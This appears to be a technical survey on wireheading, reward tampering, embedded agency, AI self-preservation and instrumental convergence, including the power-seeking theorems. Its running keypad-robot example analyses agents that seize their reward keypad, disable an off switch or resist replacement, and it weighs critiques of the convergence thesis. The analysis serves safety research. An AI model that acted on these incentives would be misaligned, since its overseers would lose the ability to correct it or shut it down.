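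| By the function the user intends, treating the user's input as evidence | Goes to the user at once, then collects diamonds | The designer has correctly described how the input relates to what the user wants |
| By the function that would exist if it had followed a fixed, safe policy | Predicts that diamonds would pay, and collects them | The agent can predict what would have happened under that policy |

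Judging plans by the present function works because later changes to the function don't affect a plan's score. The agent at time $k$ maximises $\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta^R_k)$ instead of $\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta^R_t)$. In this report's terms, it has a utility function over states. But the agent must apply the function to futures it has only predicted. The keypad robot's function is the supervisor's own judgement, so the designers would have to write that judgement down or train a model of it.

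The designs that learn what the user wants have different weaknesses. They give the agent a reason to seek more information, which is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues note that this could include interrogating the user by force. An agent that misunderstands how the user's input relates to the user's wishes may also dismiss a genuine correction, much as Carey's faulty robot did.

None of this prevents tampering with the inputs. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that stops driving because it has found a fault in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to have arrived. An agent that shares a camera with its reward function has some reason to keep the picture accurate, because it needs the information, but it loses that reason if the two use separate cameras.

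One remedy is to let the reward depend on the whole history of actions and observations, so that it can penalise covering the lens. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, there is a reward function that rewards only that policy. But a designer who could write that function would already know the policy and could program it directly. The other remedy is to apply the reward function to what the agent believes about the world instead of what it sees. That idea came from work on agents with utility functions.

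### Pointing a utility function at the world

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, starts from the complaint that reinforcement learning can only produce agents whose goal is expected reward, which isn't a human goal. Dewey's alternative is an agent that is unsure which utility function is right and learns from experience:

$$a^*=\arg\max_a \sum_h P(h\mid a)\sum_U P(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

Here $h$ is a possible complete history, and $P(U\mid h)$ is the probability of the utility function $U$ given that history. The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that must bring someone a sandwich, either at home or at work. The drone receives no signal to accumulate, so it has nothing to wirehead in the traditional sense.

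But its actions do affect $h$, so they may affect which utility function it ends up with. Suppose home and work are equally likely to be the right destination, and a delivery to the home succeeds nine times in ten. Setting off for home is then worth $0.5\times0.9=0.45$. If the drone could cause a message saying "home", and it updated as if every message were true, the same trip would be worth 0.9. To prevent this, Everitt and colleagues adopt a requirement from Stuart Armstrong and others that the agent's actions must not change what it expects to learn about its goal. A good updating rule would not count a message that the drone arranged as evidence.

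Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, deals with what the utility function refers to. Hibbard's agent first infers the most probable model of its environment, $q_0$, from everything it has done and observed. It then computes utility from the model's internal states $z$, which include things the agent can't currently see:

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q_0)\;u_{q_0}(h,z)$$

Hibbard gives the example of two dogs that are out of their owner's sight, probably asleep in the kitchen. The owner cares about how the dogs are rather than what is visible from the living room, so has a reason to avoid being deceived about them.

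The same holds for a cleaning robot that considers taping a photograph of a clean floor over its lens. Suppose it believes there is a 30% chance that the floor is clean. The taping is part of its history, and the photograph would look the same over a dirty floor, so the probability stays at 30% and the utility stays at 0.3 unless the robot cleans. Hibbard supports the approach with two worked examples but doesn't prove that all such agents avoid deluding themselves. This kind of utility also needs an accurate model. In a shorter note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard replies that a bad model causes simpler disasters first, as when someone mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair.

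The harder problem is that the designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard suggests that the designer provide descriptions, pictures or recordings for the agent to match to structures in the model later, but admits that they may match nothing. In the survey *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, Yampolskiy (2013) concluded that wireheading was still unsolved for self-improving machines above a certain capacity.

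A description can also match the wrong thing. If the designer specifies "clean floor" with a thousand photographs, the learned model may contain one variable for the state of the floor and another for what the camera shows. The photographs fit both, just as the past rewards in Cohen's example fitted both the number on the box and the number the camera recorded. If the robot's utility function depends on the camera variable, it will still cover its lens with the tape even though it has no reward channel, whereas a robot whose utility function depends on the floor itself has no reason to do so.

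## Self-preservation and the boundary between agent and environment

In the calculation for seizing the keypad, the robot got the same number of steps whatever it did. If the supervisor can also switch the robot off, the robot's choices affect how many steps it gets. A robot that is off collects no reward, so it seems to follow that a reward maximiser will try to stay on. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) applies the argument to any utility maximiser that takes its own vulnerability into account. Damage would make it worse at maximising its utility, so it will protect itself even if its designers never intended it to.

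The argument assumes that being off is worth less to a reward maximiser than being on. This is less obvious than it sounds, because a robot that is off receives no reward rather than a low one, and the value of receiving none depends on a convention.

### An agent outside its world

The usual definitions avoid this question by placing the agent outside its environment. Nothing in the environment can overwrite AIXI's policy, for example. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating them. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, point out that this separation makes the agent in Legg's measure immortal. They add that an agent unaware that something could alter its memory or hardware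 may take large risks.

Orseau qualifies this in an interview, Muehlhauser's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013). Even an agent of this kind can predict that an anvil will fall on its body, because its sensors and motors belong to the environment. It can foresee that it will then perceive nothing, receive no reward and do nothing. But it can't foresee a change to the way it computes. The keypad robot, built this way, could predict the loss of its camera and wheels, but not a technician's edit to its planning program.

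### Death as missing probability

AIXI also has a more unusual way to represent its end. Its hypotheses are programs that produce percepts, and some of them stop producing anything partway through. No algorithm can remove all of these programs, because no general method can tell whether a program will stop (the halting problem). The probabilities AIXI gives to the possible next percepts may therefore add up to less than 1. If it gives 0.7 to a reward of 1 and 0.2 to a reward of 0, then 0.1 is missing.

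Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing part as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. For a hypothesis $\nu$, after history $h$ and action $a$, it is

$$L_\nu(ha) = 1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid ha)$$

where $e$ ranges over the possible percepts. The agent acts only after a new percept, so if none arrives it never acts again. Expected reward is a sum over percepts, and a percept that never comes adds nothing to it. Martin and colleagues prove that the agent therefore values every policy exactly as if death were a state that it could never leave and that paid 0 at every step. Nobody has to choose this 0, because it follows from the way the sum works.

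If rewards can't be negative, the total of 0 that an agent gets after death is the worst possible. An agent that knows its environment therefore never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death if another action is worth more than 0. If all rewards are negative, it always takes a fatal action when one is available.

Suppose the keypad robot can drive into a stairwell and destroy itself. Suppose also that the supervisor stops entering 1 for a clean floor and 0 for a dirty one, and enters 0 and −1 instead:

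| Option | Steps | Total with rewards 0 and 1 | Total with rewards −1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 20 | 16 | −4 |
| Seize the keypad | 20 | 18 | −2 |
| Drive into the stairwell | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The supervisor's opinion of the floor is the same on both scales, and seizing the keypad beats cleaning by 2 on both. But on the second scale the robot prefers the stairwell to either. (Discounting at 0.95 gives the same 16 and −4 for a robot that would otherwise clean forever.)

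Adding a constant $c$ to every reward changes the expected total over a lifetime of $T$ steps as follows:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}(r_t+c)\Big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big]+c\,\mathbb{E}[T]$$

When every option lasts 20 steps, adding $c$ to the reward at each step changes every total by $20c$, so the ranking stays the same. When an action can shorten $T$, a negative $c$ favours that action and a positive $c$ counts against it. The cleaning robot's preference between cleaning and the stairwell reverses at $c=-0.8$. At $c=-0.5$, the robot loses reward on its bad steps, but 20 steps of cleaning give a total reward of 6, so it avoids the stairwell.

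This is consistent with the rule that the zero point of a utility function is arbitrary. Adding the same amount to every total would not change the ranking, but adding it to every step changes the totals of long and short lives by different amounts. A designer can remove this difference by including death as an explicit state whose reward shifts with the others. Death then has a reward of −1 per step on the second scale, for a total of −20 over the 20 steps, and ranks last again.

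Martin and colleagues suggest that the effect could serve as a tripwire. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough to find a way, ideally before it improved itself into a superintelligence. They concede that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, since it might find that the quickest way to be destroyed is to frighten people into destroying it. The tripwire also fails if the agent can take over its reward signal. If a robot's rewards are entered on a keypad that still accepts a 1, the robot can seize the keypad and give itself enough reward to prefer survival.

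### Becoming sure of survival

AIXI has to estimate its chance of death from experience, but it can learn only from the steps it survives. Suppose it starts with equal belief in two environments that give the same percepts in the same proportions, except that one kills it with probability 1% at each step and the other never does. Each step AIXI survives is slightly more likely in the safe environment, so its belief shifts that way, and only its death could count as evidence for the risky one. Its belief in the risky environment falls to about 27% after 100 steps and under 1% after 500, even though the danger hasn't changed.

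Martin and colleagues prove that in any computable environment AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, on the path it actually takes, approaches 0. An AIXI with positive rewards tries to survive, but it comes to ignore the risks it keeps taking. The result doesn't extend to actions AIXI never tries. If one action is always safe and another is a jump off a cliff, AIXI never jumps, so it gets no evidence about the cliff and can keep predicting that the jump would kill it.

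### Missing probability as ignorance

It is disputed whether missing probability has anything to do with death. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter write that they know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide. A hypothesis may run out of predictions, which is a defect in the hypothesis and not a sign of danger to the agent. They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. The agent then considers every way of spreading it over possible continuations and judges a policy by the worst of them.

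When the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation gives 0 forever, so reading the missing probability as ignorance gives the same value as reading it as death. Otherwise the two values can differ. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each use of action 2 carries a one-half chance that no further percept arrives. The reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$, so always choosing action 1 is worth 1. Always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3 if the missing probability means death. If it means ignorance, the agent assumes the lowest available reward, which is 1, for the missing steps, and always choosing action 2 is worth 4/3. A third convention rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. This removes the chance of stopping from the calculation, so always choosing action 2 is worth 2.

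The ignorance reading also removes the effect of shifting the rewards. On the keypad robot's second scale, the worst continuation gives a reward of −1 at each of 20 steps, so a future without predictions is worse than cleaning, just as on the first scale. But Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism. An optimistic agent would assume the highest reward where it has no predictions, and so would seek the situations that a pessimist avoids.

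### Code that the environment can rewrite

In all these versions, the agent's program stays intact when the messages stop. In 2011, Ring and Orseau moved the program into the environment, which could then read and rewrite it. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment still ran the program. An agent in this setting is mortal because a change to its code can leave it unable to pursue its goal. Ring and Orseau compared the four agents from their delusion-box study with a survival agent, which gets 1 at each step if its code is still the original and 0 otherwise.

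They argue that the reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like the survival agent if it has a delusion box, can still see the world, and can be replaced only by a "simpleton" program that repeats one action and sets its reward to 0. An intact agent uses the box to get a reward of 1 at every step, so its reward is 1 exactly when its code is intact. The keypad robot is in much the same position once it holds the keypad, since its total reward is then the number of steps it stays in working order.

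Shifting the rewards makes no difference here, because the simpleton goes on receiving rewards and the number of steps is fixed. The result depends on the simpleton earning less. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes a thought experiment in which an agent is offered more reward than it could get in any other way if it makes itself unable to do anything but a default action. A reward maximiser accepts. The keypad robot would give up the reward of 18 it could get by seizing the keypad and become a simpleton with a guaranteed reward of 1 on each of 20 steps. It protects its code only for the reward the code earns. Once it has accepted, it can't do anything about it if the offer turns out to be false.

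Agents without a reward signal protect themselves too. The prediction-seeking agent has reason to protect the program that feeds it predictable inputs, but to notice threats it must observe the real world, which causes prediction errors. The knowledge-seeking agent needs its intelligence to learn, but it never becomes a pure survival agent because it can't learn just by staying intact. An agent that can rewrite itself might also change its own goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) proposes much the same remedy as for reward tampering, which is that the agent should foresee the effects of a change and judge them by its present utility function.

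Orseau and Ring went further in 2012 and removed the outside computer, so that the environment itself computes the agent. The agent is now a block of bits, $\pi_1$, of at most a given length. Its later states $\pi_2,\pi_3,\dots$ are whatever the environment makes of it:

$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

Here $\rho$ is the probability of each next state, $u$ is the utility and $\gamma_t$ is its weight at step $t$. The formula contains no separate actions or observations. The programmers make the only choice when they choose the first block, and they are part of the environment too.

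Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a grid of cells that follow simple rules, in which one pattern is the agent's "heart". Utility is 1 while the heart keeps its shape, and moving patterns from outside can destroy it. The best initial program is the one whose heart is likely to last longest, and it may need sophisticated behaviour to avoid them. But this agent preserves itself because the utility function rewards keeping the heart intact. They also mention a utility function that counts the live cells in the whole grid, and the best program for that function might not last.

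Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a framework with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. In the interview, Orseau answered similar complaints by saying, "don't blame the framework, blame the real world." An AI that can copy itself and spread over many machines has no obvious boundary, so it is unclear what would count as its death.

### Choosing from inside the world

The general problem is usually called embedded agency, after Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019). An embedded agent has no fixed input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything else. It can't hold a complete model of the world, so unlike AIXI, it can't start from a list of hypotheses that includes the true one.

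Even comparing two options becomes difficult. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that can take \$5 or \$10 and knows its own program. It searches for proofs about what each choice would bring, and takes the \$10 unless it proves that the \$5 is better. Suppose it proves "if I take the \$5 I get \$5, and if I take the \$10 I get \$0". It then takes the \$5, which makes the statement true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false first half is always true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement. An agent that searches long enough therefore finds this proof and takes the \$5. An embedded agent that compares staying on with shutting down faces the same difficulty, since it will do only one of them.

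The most direct way to embed AIXI is to have it predict its own actions along with its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter tested this idea on an environment in which each reward copies the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, the predictor never comes to reliably assign high probability to the copied reward. Those sequences are incomputable and the agent might never produce them, so it is unknown whether the agent would fail in practice. Rescaling the probabilities to make up for the missing probability fixes the problem in deterministic environments.

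*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* takes a more elaborate approach, in which agents form hypotheses about "universes" that include themselves. A mathematical device called a reflective oracle lets these hypotheses include the true universe even when that universe contains other agents of the same kind. The agents' predictions of themselves and each other then converge on the truth. An agent can also treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent of this kind cooperates with an exact copy of itself because it expects the copy to make the same choice.

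This fixes the account of self-prediction, but an agent that correctly predicts an action will be its last still needs a value for what happens afterward.

### What being off is worth

Reward maximisation alone doesn't make an agent value survival. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and death yields 0 from then on, a reward maximiser prefers any life with some reward to death. Subtracting 1 from every reward during life, while leaving death at 0, makes it prefer death to any life in which it ever receives less than the maximum reward. The claim that reward maximisers preserve themselves therefore relies on the customary 0-to-1 scale, or on an explicit assumption that shutdown yields less reward than continuing.

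A goal about the world doesn't need this convention. Suppose a robot's utility function counts the steps at which the floor is clean. Over 20 steps, the robot can keep the floor clean for 16, and without the robot it would be clean for none, so the robot prefers to survive. Subtracting 1 from every step changes the totals to −4 with the robot and −20 without it, because steps still count after the robot is gone. The robot therefore still prefers to survive.

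A robot with a utility function over floors would prefer to be replaced if a better robot were ready to keep the floor clean for 18 steps. A reward maximiser on the usual scale would resist replacement, because it would receive none of its successor's rewards.

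## Instrumental convergence and the assumptions it needs

The instrumental convergence thesis holds that an agent with almost any final goal has a reason to stay on and acquire resources, because both help achieve that goal. This applies whether the goal is to clean floors, win at chess or compute digits of pi.

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, predicted that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, gives the example of a chess robot that takes whichever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. A change to its software would affect everything it does afterwards, so it has a strong reason to improve itself and an equally strong reason to check that no improvement alters its goal. It protects its utility function, because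 a later version with a different one would work towards something else. It resists being turned off, because it would then play no more chess. It also acquires space, time, energy and matter regardless of who gets hurt, because these help with almost any goal.

Something like a reward signal appears at only one point in Omohundro's talk. The robot probably has a register that counts the games it has won, and it would wirehead if its utility function were "make this register as big as possible". His argument that the robot would resist shutdown doesn't use the register.

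Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, also leaves reward out. He takes intelligence to be skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and argues that more or less any level of it could be combined with more or less any final goal (the orthogonality thesis). The argument for self-preservation starts from a goal that extends into the future. An agent that survives will often be able to make such a goal more likely to be achieved, and a capable planner will recognise this and so have a reason to survive. It must also keep its goal, or its later actions will serve something else. Bostrom thinks keeping the goal matters more than survival for software, since a program that can copy itself may have little reason to protect one copy if others pursue the same goal.

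In exceptional cases, an agent might change its goals to make a promise believable, or discard part of a utility function that takes too many resources to store. But the basic argument requires only that an agent has a goal about the future, can plan, and will keep that goal if nobody interferes. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, compares this to Aristotle's hypothetical necessity, in which certain conditions have to hold if a system is to achieve a given end over a long period.

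### The keypad robot with an off switch

Suppose the supervisor will switch the keypad robot off after step 10 of a 20-step shift, and the robot can spend one step disabling the switch. For simplicity, each step is now long enough for the robot to try to clean one room, and it succeeds four times out of five. A robot that values rooms cleaned expects to clean $0.8\times10=8$ rooms if it complies and $0.8\times19=15.2$ if it disables the switch.

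A reward maximiser gets the same totals from those two plans, on the usual scale where rewards run from 0 to 1 and being off pays 0. The two robots differ over the keypad, which still takes two steps to seize:

| Plan | Rooms cleaned | Reward received |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and comply | 8 | 8 |
| Seize the keypad and comply | at most 6.4 | 8 |
| Disable the switch and clean | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| Disable the switch and seize the keypad | at most 13.6 | 17 |

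The robot that values rooms gains nothing from using the keypad, but it gains 7.2 rooms by disabling the switch. Replacing reward with a utility function over rooms therefore removes the incentive to wirehead but not the incentive to resist shutdown.

We can use the same figures to test the assumption that the robot's goal persists. If a technician plans to reprogram the robot at step 10 to polish windows, rather than switch it off, the result is just as bad by the robot's present goal, so the robot still has 7.2 rooms to gain by preventing it. But if the robot expects its goal to drift to polishing windows after step 10 whatever it does, staying on adds no clean rooms. Disabling the switch then wastes a step and leaves it with 7.2 rooms instead of 8.

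### Goals that remove the incentive

A robot that cares only about the present step never disables the switch, because it would clean nothing during that step. This holds only when the horizon is very short. At step 10, a robot that counts the present step and the next one is indifferent, since it can clean on either step but not both. If it counts three steps, it disables the switch.

Capping the goal is less reliable. Suppose the robot's goal is six clean rooms, and a seventh adds nothing. Ten steps are enough about 97% of the time, so at the start of the shift, disabling the switch raises its chance of success by about three percentage points. If it has cleaned six rooms by step 10 and is certain of it, the incentive disappears. But an agent may never be fully certain. Bostrom imagines one whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can keep using resources to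 check that they meet the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but the agent continues as long as it has no better use for the resources. The cap therefore needs a penalty for further activity. If six clean rooms are worth 1 and each extra step subtracts 0.01, the robot stops once its remaining doubt is below 1%.

The designers could also make the robot value obedience. If the penalty for disabling the switch equals the reward for eight rooms, the plan is worth $15.2-8=7.2$, and complying is better. But in a shift of 200 steps, disabling the switch with the same penalty is worth $0.8\times199-8=151.2$, so the penalty is far too small. Giving obedience absolute priority would solve this, but Skalse and Abate found that a Markov reward can't express that kind of priority exactly. The robot may also find a way to stay on that the penalty doesn't cover. Omohundro considers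 a system that feels revulsion at changing its own code, and expects it to get around this by building other agents to do the work.

### Useful to have, worth pursuing

All of these variations change what else the robot values or how far ahead it looks, and several philosophers think the thesis takes too much for granted on both counts. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that discussions tend to merge:

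- Goal realisation: certain things, such as power, would make a wide range of goals likelier to succeed.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: they would pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

In stating the thesis, Bostrom asserts goal realisation and infers goal pursuit from it. Thorstad objects that agents have several goals at once. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. The keypad robot fits goal pursuit if it disables its switch to clean 7.2 more rooms, but that doesn't show that it would lock everyone out of the building, let alone take over the world.

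The usual informal argument for the catastrophic claim is that people will deploy misaligned agents, and that these agents would disempower humanity. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned but harmless. The argument needs agents that care far too little about human disempowerment, or that value something else so much that it outweighs this concern. Thorstad doubts that the known failures are evidence of such extreme misalignment, since many come from very simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that collected keys and ignored the chests they opened. When asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, the language model GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

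That answer is weak evidence. It shows that the model can recognise what people would object to, but an agent with quite different goals could do the same. Thorstad has a stronger point about what the argument has to establish. The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and Bostrom says explicitly that it doesn't cover how easy each would be to build. Predicting what trained systems will do also requires evidence about their goals.

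*Instrumental Divergence* criticises the same inference because something can be useful for many ends and still not be worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many ends, but Gallow doesn't try to become one because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire wealth and technology with few downsides. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says there will be few is already assuming something about the superintelligence's desires.

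Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, focuses on Bostrom's idea that acquiring resources "promotes" almost any goal. On a natural reading, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. Sharadin argues that this has to mean more likely than under a particular alternative, because no fixed baseline works. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none does promote almost any goal, but this is alarming only if agents face that choice. It would also be alarming if most goals were promoted by acquiring extreme rather than moderate resources, but they aren't. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million. The result is the same if promoting a goal instead means making the world match it more closely, because being richer doesn't in itself bring the world closer to one in which the person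 has the gum.

Bostrom's paperclip example partly answers this, since an agent with spare resources could always use them to make success a little more certain. Bostrom adds that an advanced agent could reach much of the universe by building one self-reproducing space probe. But he grants that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks such technology or has equally powerful competitors. Sharadin replies that even when a goal is open-ended, like computing digits of pi, having vast resources is different from pursuing them, because the attempt is difficult and can fail disastrously. Sharadin also points out that Bostrom hasn't shown that most goals are open-ended.

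These objections are weaker when applied to self-preservation. The keypad robot does have to choose between complying and disabling the switch, so 15.2 and 8 are the right values to compare. It also risks little reward by trying. If it waits until step 10, a failed attempt loses it only that step's cleaning, worth 0.8, while success gains it ten more steps, worth 8. The attempt is worthwhile unless it fails more than nine times in ten. An agent that tries to take the world's resources when it could carry on undisturbed has much more to lose.

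### Goals drawn at random

A claim about "almost any goal" can be tested more exactly by drawing an agent's goals at random and calculating what it would do. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and gives each possible world $W$ a number $D(W)$ for how well it satisfies Sia's desires. The numbers are random and independent of one another. They all have the same average, and each is as likely to be a given amount above it as below it.

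In any single decision, Sia is then exactly as likely to prefer act $A$ to act $B$ as the reverse. The expected utility of each act is a weighted average of these random numbers, so the difference between the two is as likely to be positive as negative. With three or more acts, some can be likelier than others to come out best. If $P_A(W)$ is the probability of world $W$ given act $A$, and desires follow a normal distribution, the spread of possible expected utilities for $A$ is proportional to

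$$\|P_A\|=\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

The spread in an act's expected utility, across the desires Sia might have, is 1 if the act leads to one world for certain and 0.5 if it leads to any of four worlds with equal probability. A wider spread makes an act more likely to be the best (and also the worst), so Sia tends to favour acts that leave less to chance. Gallow sees no reason to think that such acts usually include gaining resources or becoming more intelligent, since a smarter Sia might be harder to predict.

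When Sia makes a sequence of decisions, two more biases appear, one towards keeping its desires and the other towards acts that allow more choices later. For the first, suppose Sia can either keep its desires and choose between two prizes, or change them and be certain to take the first prize. If its liking for each of the three resulting worlds is an independent draw from the same distribution, the probability is 2/3 that the best world is one where it keeps its desires. For the second, suppose complying with the off switch leads to one known outcome, while disabling it allows a choice among ten others. With random desires of the same kind, the probability is 10/11 that the best outcome requires disabling the switch.

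Gallow warns against equating this bias with self-preservation. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. If Sia's desires are random, it is more likely to choose roulette, because roulette can lead to more choices. Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis contains "grains of truth" but doesn't imply that catastrophe is the default outcome.

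### Power as a range of options

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to state precisely what is true in the instrumental convergence thesis. Earlier formal work mostly assumed an agent that maximises a discounted sum of rewards. Tarsney instead allows any utility function over final outcomes. This drops the reward framing but still assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and expects its utilities to stay the same.

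Tarsney describes a situation by the lotteries it makes available, meaning the probability distributions over outcomes that an agent could bring about through its later choices. A "random agent" has a utility function drawn without favouring any outcome in advance or ruling out any function, except that the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes. A ranking of situations is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two situations as the lower. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to do so, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. Whether power passes depends on how it is defined:

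| More power means | Convergence |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other situation offers, and more | Strict |
| The same, with room to go further in every direction | Absolute |
| A wider range once outcomes are relabelled | Weak only |
| The same, with room to go further in every direction | Strict |

Survival usually gives an agent more power in the most demanding sense. A destroyed agent can't influence anything, so it has only one lottery over outcomes. A surviving agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it can also choose others.

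This assumes that the agent doesn't care about the difference between standing idle and being off. Gallow argues that real-world decisions are different because an agent can have desires about its own choices, and the keypad robot, for example, might dislike having disobeyed. Tarsney accepts that a strong enough aversion to seeking power would rule out absolute convergence. But someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals has no reason to think such an aversion is more likely than an attraction to power, so Tarsney suspects that the odds would still favour seeking power.

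Gallow also objects that some definitions make the value of power trivial. If power is the ability to pursue one's ends at no cost, then it is useful only in the trivial sense that free birthday candles are. Tarsney responds that even simple results can have consequences for behaviour, because an agent that strictly prefers a more powerful position will accept some risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

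No definition of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are four equally likely outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three at 1/3 each. Another lets it raise any one to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that accepts any outcome but the fourth can guarantee an acceptable one from the first position, but has at best a 5/6 chance from the second. An agent that wants only one outcome has a 1/3 chance of getting it from the first position and a 1/2 chance from the second. Which position offers more useful power therefore depends on how many of the outcomes the agent would accept.

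The disagreement about goals matters less when an agent could gain near-absolute power. An agent that can bring about almost any outcome with near certainty can satisfy almost any utility function, so most agents would be tempted to seek such power unless they already expect to do well without it or would lose a lot by trying. Tarsney thinks convergence may have relatively little predictive power in a world of many strong competitors, where no agent can become that powerful and trying is dangerous.

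Even absolute power need not come at anyone else's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each friend then has complete power over the order. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, so whether a powerful AI would disempower people depends on how much its goals conflict with theirs. Tarsney doesn't claim that real systems will have random goals, and allows that their values might make them disinclined to seek power or safe to trust with it.

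## Theorems about power-seeking

Several years before Tarsney and Gallow drew utility functions at random, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) did something similar with reward functions in reinforcement learning. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, they fix the states, actions and their effects in a Markov decision process, and ask which policies are optimal as the reward function varies.

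Each state has a reward, which the agent collects at every step it spends there. A policy's visit distribution lists how often the policy will visit each state, counting later visits for less:

$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}]$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_{s_t}$ is a list with a 1 for the state the agent occupies at step $t$ and a 0 for every other state. The policy's value is the sum, over all states, of the state's entry in the visit distribution times its reward. The set of visit distributions available from a state therefore describes everything the agent can do from there, whatever its reward function is.

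Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They take a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over reward functions, work out how much reward the best policy for each function would earn from state $s$, and average:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

$V^*_R$ is the value of the best policy for reward function $R$. The formula subtracts the current state's reward because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction in front turns the total into a per-step average, which stays finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

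### Four places to end up

Suppose the keypad robot reaches a fork at the end of its shift. One way leads to a state where it is off for good. The other leads to a corridor, from which it can enter the kitchen, the hall or the storeroom and stay there forever. The robot is so patient that only the reward of its final state matters. If every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, "off" has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The corridor has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

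These figures depend on $\mathcal{D}$. If $\mathcal{D}$ were certain to reward only "off", "off" would have the most power. To avoid relying on one choice of $\mathcal{D}$, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider all its permutations, which assign the same rewards to different states. They permute distributions over reward functions in the same way. A claim holds for "most" reward functions if, for each one, at least as many of its permutations favour the claim as oppose it.

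There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the robot's four end states. In six of them, "off" gets the 4, so the robot should shut down. In the other 18, or three-quarters, it should avoid shutdown.

The proofs rely on swapping rewards. If an assignment of rewards makes "off" best, exchanging the rewards of "off" and the kitchen makes the kitchen best. Different assignments stay different after the swap, so the assignments that make "off" best can't outnumber those that make another option best.

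Turner and colleagues use this idea to prove two theorems about options. One state offers more options than another if, after swapping the names of some states, its visit distributions include all of the other's and at least one more. The first theorem is that the state with more options has at least as much power for most distributions over reward functions. The second is that if two actions lead into separate regions, and one region contains a renamed copy of everything the other offers, entering that region is optimal at least as often as entering the other.

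Both theorems hold for every discount factor, but few environments contain such exact copies. For an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, we need only compare the states and cycles it could end up in. Such an agent tends not to end up in any given state, and because it can't leave shutdown, it tends to avoid shutdown altogether. The keypad robot at the fork is an example. If it cared only about the next step, it would compare "off" with the corridor itself, and half the assignments would favour "off".

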